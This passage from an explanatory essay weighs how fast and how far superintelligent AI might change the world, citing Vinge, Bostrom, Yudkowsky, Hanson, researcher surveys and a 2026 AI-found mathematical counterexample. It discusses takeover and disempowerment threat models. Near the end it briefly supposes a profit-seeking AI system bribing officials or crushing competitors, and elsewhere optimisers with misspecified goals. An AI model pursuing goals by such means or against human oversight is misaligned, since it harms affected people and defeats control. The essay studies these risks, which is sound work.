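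Max More, a philosopher who led the Extropian movement, gave one of the best replies to this worry in the 1998 exchange, though he was arguing against Vinge's picture of an overnight transformation. More accepted that human-level AI would come and could think very fast. But he argued that a fast thinker would still need to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world, it would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would be slow. More therefore forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity". A few such minds would make little difference, and millions working together would bring impressively swift improvements but no sudden break with the past.

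More's evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised their work and productivity seemed to improve. He made an exception for the case where advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence, because physical changes would then be much quicker.

Vinge agreed that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and hoped for one, but he expected the transition to be very fast. He thought people would replace even technology they had invested heavily in, because the new technology would be so much better and so easy to install. Each of them was right about part of the economy. Anyone with a phone can try a new AI model within minutes of its release, while air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century.

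More's argument is weaker if the fast thinkers don't have to join slow organisations. Thousands of AI systems could staff a new company with no old habits to change. It would still need permits, suppliers and customers, but it might take business from its slower competitors instead of waiting for them to reform.

### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy. In slides based on the essay and sharing its title, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early users learn what they can do with them. Finally, people and organisations adapt their habits, structures and rules. Each stage has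 its own speed limits, and better AI does not automatically remove them.

Caution slowed AI down in hospitals and on roads, which gave people time to find its faults. Prospect describes how AI tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often failed when hospitals used them on real patients. Self-driving cars took far longer than their developers expected because many unusual situations arise on real roads.

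In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many opportunities to intervene after a new ability appears in the laboratory. They said this would hold even if AI could improve itself, because a better design cannot remove the many limits on AI's power that lie outside it. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

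According to the guide, access to AI is also not the same as use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to reasoning, or "thinking", models, fewer than 1% of them used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

The ChatGPT figure is less impressive than it looks. Users had to choose a thinking model from a menu, and few did. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose for them, the use of thinking models rose sharply. The barrier was product design, and OpenAI removed it with one release. The doctors' figure is more relevant to slow institutions, but it is two years old. ChatGPT has also continued to spread, reaching 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI.

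The effects on the economy have been harder to see. Thompson (2026) considers whether AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* and, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply in the Knight Institute essay, agrees with them that AI is affecting work slowly. As of May 2026, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This suggests that most firms had not yet reorganised around AI, or at least had not replaced many people with it.

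However, adoption can be very fast in a few places, including the AI industry, even when the average is slow. Anthropic's staff, for example, did not need decades to change how they write code. If the organisations that adopt AI fastest are also the ones that build it, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms will do little to restrain them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The logic is sound, because growth can look ordinary in the years before it speeds up. But slow early effects are not evidence that an explosion will follow.

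### Who has to wait?

Thompson and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more sharply about danger. Thompson thinks that AI's unexpected new abilities, especially in hacking and biology, may justify extraordinary measures by governments. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, but they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology.

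So slow diffusion restrains careful people more than reckless ones. The American drug company had to wait for Kelsey's permission, but someone using AI to break into a power station would not ask for any.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that automatically find software flaws on a scale no person could match. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. The transition was still painful, and for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the current transition to be smooth either, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. Their proposals include paying experts to find flaws in such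 systems and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They concede that the American government is not good at work that requires many agencies to cooperate.

The plotters of a coup could use AI for planning and hacking immediately. But they couldn't do without soldiers and officials until the army and civil service ran on AI, and governments are among the slowest to adopt it. In every ministry that still depends on people, someone can refuse an order. Governments that automate for ordinary reasons, such as cost, could remove this protection without meaning to.

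Differences between countries may also keep some mistakes local. Jedlička criticises the gradual disempowerment scenario for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over how companies deploy AI. If one of them makes a serious mistake, the others may see it in time to avoid it, as Americans did with thalidomide. This is less likely if they all use the same few models, or if each is afraid of falling behind.

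### Which checks weaken, and which persist?

| Check | Prospects | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals combine | Disputed | Whether a leader could get far ahead before others reacted, and whether nuclear deterrence would still work |
| Rulers need soldiers and workers | Weakens | How much of the army, government and economy runs without people |
| Rulers die | Weakens | Whether an AI system could preserve a ruler's aims without drifting |
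| Inventions spread | Persists for now | Whether imitation speeds up along with research, and whether developers keep publishing their models |
| Mistakes stay local | Disputed | Whether the mistake has to pass through slow institutions or can spread as software |

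## Why expect an extreme outcome instead of a moderate one?

An outcome can be extreme in how much it changes the world or in how good or bad it is. Industrialisation changed nearly everything about daily life, but few people would call it purely good or purely bad, because it brought both vaccines and poison gas. Even if the checks on power and error failed, the world could likewise change a great deal without the outcome being extremely good or bad.

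People who expect an extreme outcome from AI tend to combine three different arguments. The first is that the range of possible abilities and technologies extends far beyond the human range. The second is that positive feedback makes moderate outcomes unstable. The third is that a powerful optimiser, meaning anything very good at steering the world towards what it values, will neglect everything else.

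### How far could things go?

Nothing suggests that the smartest people are close to the limit of possible intelligence. Signals in human nerves travel at about 120 metres a second at most, while those in a computer travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A baby's brain has to fit through the birth canal and an adult's runs on about 20 watts, but a data centre can be much larger and use far more power.

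The range of possible technologies can also be much wider than the range people have seen. Until August 1945, the heaviest bomb anyone had dropped weighed about 10 tonnes. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested one with the force of about 50 million.

However, some ranges are narrow. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence will play it better. And a wide range shows only that an extreme outcome is possible. Countries have had enormous bombs for decades, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

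### A ball on a ridge

The second argument does predict where the world will go. Its simplest mathematical form is

dx/dt = a·x − x³

Let x be the state of the world on a scale from bad to good, with 0 in the middle, and let a be a positive constant. The term a·x is positive feedback, which pushes x further from 0. The term −x³ pushes it back. This second term is negligible near 0 but grows faster than a·x, so x stops at either √a or −√a. Mathematicians call this a double-well model, because x behaves like a ball on a ridge between two valleys.

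Suppose a is 1 and two worlds start almost exactly in the middle:

| Time | World that starts at 0.01 | World that starts at −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| 6 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Careful balancing delays an extreme outcome only slightly. A world that starts ten times closer to the middle takes only 2.3 units of time longer to fall away from it.

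But this result depends on the model's assumptions. If a is negative, both terms push x back towards 0, and the middle is stable. Even when a is positive, the valleys can be close together. If a is 0.01, the ball still rolls off the ridge, but it stops at 0.1, which might be too small a change for anyone to notice. An unstable middle leads to an extreme outcome only if the stable states are far away, which brings us back to the first argument.

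### Does the leader take everything?

A single number also poorly describes a world with many companies, countries and ideas of how to live. An urn of coloured balls is a better model of the share of the world each ends up with.

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The feedback is positive, because each red draw makes the next more likely to be red, but neither colour tends to take over. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. Red's share eventually settles, but it could settle anywhere, with an 80% chance of being between 10% and 90%. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, red's final share is between 30% and 70% about 93% of the time.

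In this urn, the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to its share of the balls. If the chance is instead proportional to the square of the number of balls, a colour with 60 balls out of 100 has a 69% chance of being drawn next. Eventually every remaining draw is the same colour, and that colour's share approaches 100%. With weaker reinforcement, such as a chance proportional to the square root of the number of balls, the urn moves towards half and half.

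The same threshold separates exponential from hyperbolic growth. Suppose one of two rivals starts 10% ahead. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays 10% ahead. If both grow hyperbolically, with e at 0.5 and k at 0.03, the leader is 3.5 times as large in year 60 and 42 times as large in year 63. For two AI companies with equal computing power and perfect secrecy, better software would make the leader pull away only if r, the returns to research, were above 1. Imitation would narrow the gap.

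Positive feedback alone therefore does not make an extreme outcome likely. The feedback must also be stronger than proportional and act on the whole world at once. Drivers within a country, for example, are under overwhelming pressure to use the same side of the road. But about a third of the world's people live in countries that drive on the left, and the world has stayed mixed because a driver in Japan doesn't need to match a driver in France.

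### What an optimiser leaves out

The third argument does not depend on feedback. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. He thought a good future would have a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible hobbies, while a bad one would be dull.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A powerful mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery, but not care whether it had really discovered anything. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky said he did not know whether that was possible. In each case the mind gets nearly everything right, but one omission ruins the result. Yudkowsky claimed that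 more than one omission could do this, not that every omission would.

He also rejected the hope that a sufficiently intelligent mind would notice its mistake. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will evaluate any change to its goals by how many paperclips the change would produce, so it has no reason to make itself capable of boredom.

This argument depends partly on whether each extra unit of resources adds less value than the last. Suppose an AI has 100 units to divide between two things that people value equally, but it weights them 51 to 49. If every unit adds the same value, the AI spends all 100 on the first thing. If value rises only with the square root of spending, it spends 52 on the first and 48 on the second, so the slightly wrong weights do little harm. But if the AI gives the second thing no weight at all, it spends nothing on it in either case, which is disastrous.

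*On the fragility of values*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction. Suppose an AI has a full and correct description of human values but also some unrelated aim. If it can satisfy people without giving up much of its other aim, the world it runs will be good. On this view, values are fragile while someone is trying to define them but fairly robust once they are defined correctly.

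The same discussion includes the objection that things nobody is trying to maximise may still turn up in large quantities, as carbon dioxide does in the modern world. This is true but offers little comfort, because carbon dioxide is a by-product that people neglected while pursuing other things, which is what Yudkowsky was worried about.

A harder problem for the argument is that people's values also differ. If every small difference removed most of a world's value, one person's ideal world would be nearly worthless to their neighbour. That may be the case, as nobody has ever had enough power to test it. But most people's values have a lot in common, including a dislike of endless repetition. Today's AI systems also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are unlikely to miss this dislike completely. They are also less likely to miss other values this basic, although a system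 can describe a value accurately without caring about it.

### Bostrom's tracks and his two stable ends

Bostrom combined the ideas of an optimiser and of stable states in his 1998 comments on Vinge. He expected superintelligence to have whatever values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and to be powerful enough to remake the world to fit those values. Each plausible set of values therefore defines an attractor, a state towards which the world would move from many starting points. For Bostrom, this is the state that contains as much as possible of whatever the creators valued. He called this the "track hypothesis" because once events were on one of these tracks, they would continue to its end.

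For example, if the creators valued only pleasure, the superintelligence would gradually rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produced the most pleasure. Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only goal was to make park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. Someone might build one by accident, as in Yudkowsky's paperclip example.

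The track hypothesis explains why the world might settle permanently into one state, but that state does not have to be extreme. Someone might give a superintelligence the aim of keeping the peace and otherwise leaving people alone. That outcome would also be an attractor, and life in it might be fairly familiar. The extreme outcomes come from values for which more of the same thing is always better.

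In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a different pattern, with two attractors. He imagined a "wise singleton", a single power that has no serious rivals, plans patiently and takes care to survive. If its population or technology falls too low, it dies out. Above a certain threshold, it almost certainly keeps gaining abilities until it can spread through space and last for an extremely long time. Between these two levels, the result depends on luck.

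Extinction is permanent, while a moderate outcome is unstable because small risks add up. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. But if the yearly risk halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. To last, a civilisation has to keep making itself safer, which it might do by spreading to many planets.

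This is a good argument that the middle cannot last forever, but with a risk of 0.1% a year it would usually last for centuries. The two ends also describe how long a civilisation survives, not how good life in it is, so a cruel government that ruled for a billion years would count as lasting survival.

### How the result could be mixed

Both of Bostrom's pictures are simplest when one power is in charge. If several powers with different values remained, perhaps because some of the political checks still worked, none of them could remake the whole world to suit itself.

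They might also do better by bargaining than by fighting. If one wants to preserve the Earth as it is and the other wants to build on as many distant planets as possible, each can have nearly everything it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill (*Convergence and Compromise*, 2025) consider this kind of trade one of the more plausible routes to a very good future, since even a minority that cared about doing good could bargain for much of what it valued. But they warn that threats could undo the gains. A power can threaten to bring about what its rival most dreads, and might sometimes have to carry out the threat to be believed.

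Competition does not guarantee variety either. If every power has to put all its resources into growth to keep up, the powers may become very similar, whatever they value. Several powers are more likely to produce a mixed world if each is secure enough to use some of its resources for other things.

The outcome might be extreme for a few people and moderate for everyone else. Benford thought that if a fraction of humanity advanced beyond view, the rest would barely notice. That depends on the group that advanced either needing the others or having no use for their land and energy, and neither is certain.

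### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading conferences or journals. About 2,700 of them answered a question about the effect on humanity "in the long run", assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

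Almost two-thirds of the respondents gave some probability to both extremes, and 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. But the median was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, which suggests that the typical respondent put most of the probability on the three answers in between. The journal version of the paper (Grace et al., 2025) cites a 2019 survey of 524 researchers that used the same five options. The medians, from best outcome to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, so the middle three together again received more than the two extremes.

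Most of the researchers seem to have expected extreme change with a mixed result. About 300 of those in the 2023 survey estimated the chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster 30 years after machines reached this level, and their median answer was 80%.

The survey also asked about extinction directly, in three versions that went to different people:

| Probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from | Answers | Median | Mean |
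|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first two medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey emphasises that all the wordings got similar answers, and the answers agree that the risk is not negligible. But people choosing between 5% and 10% may just be picking a small round number. In a 2022 study that the journal version also cites, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%.

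Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, although checks for bias found no large effect. Respondents to an earlier survey, from 2012–13, put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Bostrom and Müller (2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*) acknowledged in their letter to participants that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied.

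*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026, in which a panel rated how much AI would matter by 2040, for good or ill. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it would matter about as much as agriculture, and 11% that it would matter about as much as the rise of human beings. That leaves about a 30% chance that AI would matter no more than credit cards, the scale's example of a "technology of the decade". Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

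Researchers may have become more worried about the pace of AI progress. In 2023, about 35% said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. We can't infer from this how likely they think disaster is, because a person might want to slow down over a 5% chance as readily as over a 50% chance.

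### Is a good future a narrow target?

Most of these surveys treat an "extremely good" outcome as one people would recognise. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill question this in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people living in peace and freedom, on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it, and ask how much better the future could have been.

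A utopia might still be enormously worse than it could have been. Its people might mistreat conscious computer programs without realising that the programs were conscious. They might be mistaken about what makes a life go well, or settle one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies with flourishing lives. Most past societies accepted practices that now seem appalling, such as slavery, and often did not see that these were wrong.

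Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to show how one flaw could spoil so much. They score each future from 0 to 1 on five independent factors, with every score equally likely, and multiply the scores. The average result is only 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures score even half that. The multiplication makes the target narrow. If the scores are averaged instead, about 69% of futures reach at least half of the new 99.9th-percentile score.

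Multiplying the scores is reasonable for values like freedom and consciousness, because a life with no freedom, or a world with nobody conscious in it, may not be worth much however well it does otherwise. Multiplying is less convincing for variety or knowledge, where a low score might be a pity without ruining everything else.

In this model, most futures score close to zero and very few score highly, so it doesn't support the idea that the world must become either wonderful or terrible. A future with a low score need not be miserable. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that our own world, even with all the harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

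The scale is open to question. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and define the values between them by gambles. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. If their view is right, people should turn down many wonderful futures for a 60% chance of the best one and a 40% chance of extinction. They admit this is not intuitively obvious. Anyone who would refuse the gamble should count common-sense utopia as a very good outcome, and a much wider range of futures then qualifies as very good.

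## Can people predict what minds smarter than theirs will do?

Every argument about where superintelligence might lead assumes that people can predict something about it. Vinge often denied this. In his 1993 talk, he wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". He said they could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. In a 1995 *Wired* interview collected by Elon University, he called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable".

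Vinge liked to use a goldfish to explain why people can't predict what comes after the singularity. In the 1997 version that More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, you could bring Mark Twain forward to that year in a time machine and explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and Vinge thought he would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought that people would be in the goldfish's position after the singularity.

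The comparison is about understanding the world once you are in it, which is different from predicting it. Twain would have understood 1997, but he could not have predicted much of it, although he did better than most. In an 1898 story he imagined a device that let people see and hear distant places through the telephone network. *Re: The Singularity*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, makes a similar distinction, noting that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898 either and that Vinge's worry was about "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". So a long list of failed forecasts would not show that there is a wall beyond which people cannot imagine the possibilities.

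### Four reasons for being surprised

**Small causes can have large effects.** In an 1873 essay on free will, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular points", at which an influence too small to measure can decide what happens. His examples included a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight and a little word that starts a war. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, even measuring the weather ten times as accurately extends the forecast by less than a week. A superintelligence would have the same difficulty, so this kind of unpredictability has little to do with intelligence.

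**There may be no comparable past cases.** Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, the physicists who had built the bomb bet on how powerful it would be. Robert Oppenheimer guessed the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT and Edward Teller guessed 45,000. The true figure was around 20,000. Despite the physicists' expertise, their guesses differed by a factor of 150 because nobody had set off such a bomb before.

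**Events may move too fast.** *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death, includes a 2008 interview in which he mentioned the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet in 2003. He recalled that it had reached nearly all the machines it could infect in about 20 minutes. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, and a competent programmer could explain every instruction in it, but that didn't help anyone whose network had already gone down.

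**A weaker mind may be unable to grasp what a stronger one is doing**, just as a goldfish could not understand people however much time it had. Only this obstacle would put a fixed limit on prediction. People can reduce the other obstacles by measuring more carefully, developing better theories or slowing things down.

More time might help people if they used it to become smarter. Vinge recalled in the same interview that the roboticist Hans Moravec had objected to the word "singularity" at a conference in 1982. Moravec expected the change to seem smooth to anyone taking part in it, and said, "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge accepted that the barrier to prediction might then be moot, but this would be little comfort to anyone who did not want to change their brain or could not afford to.

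### The case against the goldfish

The best early criticism of the wall came in the 1998 exchange about Vinge's idea. Hanson argued that the goldfish comparison puts all creatures on a single ladder of intelligence, where nobody can understand anyone much higher up. He thought goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, and our language is general enough to describe minds very different from our own. In *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), a message to the mailing list, Hanson wrote that if we could understand a superintelligence no better than ants understand us, this would suggest "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind".

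Hanson added that people working together can understand things that no individual can. An airliner, for example, has far too many parts for one engineer to know in detail, but a group of engineers can understand it by dividing it into parts that are each simple enough for one person. A group would have no such advantage with an idea that was too complicated for any one person and could not be divided.

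Damien Sullivan, another contributor, made a similar argument from the theory of computing. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If human minds are general in the same way, a superintelligence would differ from us the way a new computer differs from an old one, not the way a computer differs from a wristwatch. Sullivan concluded that a broad-minded person with enough time and information could understand anything a superintelligence did.

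However, a person can run a program without understanding it. Someone who carried out one step a second with pencil and paper would need about 32 years to complete a billion steps, which a laptop can do in about a second. At the end they might have every number right and no idea what the program was for. Sullivan accepted that beings who thought a thousand times faster than us might "swamp us all", so even he did not think people would necessarily understand in time.

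The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what it means to call something unpredictable. A prediction can be uncertain, as long as there is reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Polls gave such a reason before Bill Clinton beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election. Nielsen thought it was ridiculous to claim that nobody can predict anything about a world with superintelligence, because that would mean nobody has any reason to think one future more likely than another.

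He also argued that physics and mathematics rule out some futures. If relativity is right, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, so a superintelligence probably cannot send such signals. In 1982 physicists proved that no machine can perfectly copy unknown quantum states. The proof used only facts known since the 1920s, which suggests that people could find further limits without new physics. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems take impractically long to solve, such as working out what an enormous circuit will do from a very short description of it.

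Nielsen's examples refute the claim that people can know nothing. But they are little help in predicting what most people would want to know, such as whether there will still be governments or jobs. Nielsen admitted that he was not sure anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even without superintelligence.

Bostrom considered unpredictability a separate and very strong claim, and he predicted that a superintelligence would send out colonists in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought economics would explain some of their behaviour. People might predict much more if they knew the first superintelligence's values, since under his track hypothesis it would remake the world to suit those values.

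He allowed that even then the details might be obscure. If a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible, people might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would produce the most, or imagine how it would feel. In that sense we might be like goldfish, but we would still know what the superintelligence was trying to do.

The programmer Hal Finney gave perhaps the most original reply, in the mailing list discussion. He noted that insects predict people quite well, within the limits of what matters to an insect. A butterfly doesn't know why a child is running towards it with a net, but it treats large moving animals as a threat and flies away. Lice and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years. People might similarly learn a few useful things about how a superintelligence would behave without understanding its thoughts.

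However, insects' rules of thumb work well only until people do something new, such as inventing an insecticide. Lice evolved resistance to several insecticides, but only because enough lice survived to breed.

### What Vinge gave up

Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the wall, but over the previous five or ten years he had found the more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He defended only his mild claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable".

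He even described a superhuman that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the conscious part makes decisions using what the unconscious part provides. A superhuman might have a conscious part no greater than ours but a vastly better unconscious. It would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

In a follow-up message, *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noticed that Vinge still liked the word. Vinge (1998) repeated the mild claim in his reply, also titled *Singularity*. But in a later interview with Blaschke, he again described the world after the singularity as "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it. In 2008 he used the goldfish analogy again, and told Orban that he was probably more inclined than most to believe that nobody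 could see past the singularity.

Vinge had an intuition, but he never gave an argument that answered Hanson's. The mild claim, that progress will become harder to understand, is much easier to defend. It is also compatible with everything Nielsen and Bostrom said, since harder to understand does not mean impossible to understand.

### An answer nobody foresaw

In July 2026 an AI system found something that had eluded mathematicians for decades, and this is one case where we can see how well people could understand such a finding afterwards. It concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are rules that move each point in space to a new point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squashes space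 around each point. If the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, the map never folds or flattens space in any small region, so it can be reversed locally. The conjecture was that the map could then be reversed everywhere, which would mean that no two points end up in the same place.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had worked on the problem during the football World Cup final. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

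(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is easy to check because only z is left when x and y are 0. Checking the others takes only arithmetic with fractions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the result with a proof-checking program (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

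Before the counterexample was found, mathematicians had some idea that one might exist, but they did not know what it would look like. Harvard's course page *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book that reported a suspicion that the conjecture was false in higher dimensions.

Two days after the announcement, Terence Tao (2026) explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why the counterexample looked like a "massive miracle". For a map of this complexity, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. The map consists of three polynomials, and general polynomials of the same degree have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

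At first people could check the answer without seeing the reason for it. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that the answer gave the "how" without the "why", and that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

Tao's commentary uses polynomial multiplication to explain how a map can be reversible locally but not everywhere, which is what a counterexample needs. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so you can't tell from the cubic alone which of three pairs you started with. But if you already know roughly which pair it was, and its two polynomials have no root in common, a small change in the cubic won't make you confuse one factor with another, so you can work out the new pair exactly.

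The remaining step was to show that a suitable collection of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could confirm this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. In August, van Dobben de Bruyn proved, without using AI, a more general theorem that explains the counterexample without choosing coordinates (*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, 2026). Gao extended the idea to every higher dimension, with Claude Fable 5 helping with the proofs and the writing (*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, 2026).

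So the counterexample was hard to foresee but took only days to understand. In September, van den Essen (2026) reached it by elementary algebra in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, making the simplest choice at each step. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and started from a clue in the AI's answer, so his derivation doesn't mean that people had nearly found the counterexample by themselves.

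This is some evidence for Hanson's view, though Fable is not a superintelligence and mathematics is an unusually favourable case. The answer fits on three lines, and anyone can check it without trusting whoever found it. A superintelligence's plan for running an economy might be long and hard to check. People also had help from AI. Van Dobben de Bruyn reports that an early geometric explanation, which appeared one day after the announcement, was found using AI, and Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot. If people come to depend on AI to explain what AI has done, they will need a way to tell when the explanation is wrong.

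People can understand what a mind has produced without being able to predict what it will produce next. Understanding the answer also did not reveal how the AI had found it. Van den Essen said this was not at all clear, so he looked for his own way to reach the answer.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

People can sometimes predict some of the results of a smarter agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. Yudkowsky called this "Vingean uncertainty". Chess is the standard example. If you could always predict a stronger player's moves, you could make them yourself and would be just as strong. But you can still predict that the stronger player will probably win.

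Chess ratings make this exact. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player finds the result easier to predict, even though the moves become harder to guess. Greater intelligence can therefore make some things about the future easier to predict, which is the opposite of what Vinge's wall suggests.

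Ratings can predict who will win a chess game only because we know that the players want to win and the rules define winning exactly. If a grandmaster plays a six-year-old and wants her to enjoy herself, the rating formula may predict the wrong winner. The ratings also come from a long record of games, and no such record exists for a superintelligence competing with everyone else. Skill must also affect the result, which it soon stops doing in noughts and crosses because players learn how to force a draw.

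We can also know a system's goal without being able to predict much about its side effects. Suppose a company orders a very capable AI system to raise its profits. We can predict that profits will go up, but not whether the system will invent a better product, bribe an official or drive a competitor out of business. People living near the company's factory may care much more about the method than about the profits.

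Vinge had once suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the singularity people could achieve any goal they could state, provided they could measure success objectively. In his reply to Nielsen, he accepted that some clear goals are impossible, such as those that break the laws of physics. With that correction, his suggestion is close to Vingean uncertainty. At the start of 2026, for example, people could reasonably have predicted that better AI would settle more mathematical conjectures, even though they couldn't have known which ones or how. We can check objectively whether a counterexample works, but we have no agreed measure of how well a society is doing, and we may not know what a superintelligence is trying to achieve.

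### Steps that almost any goal requires

Even a beginner can predict some of a grandmaster's moves. If the grandmaster's king is in check and there is only one legal move, the next move is certain. A superintelligence might also have to take certain steps whatever its final goals were, in which case we could predict those steps without knowing its goals.

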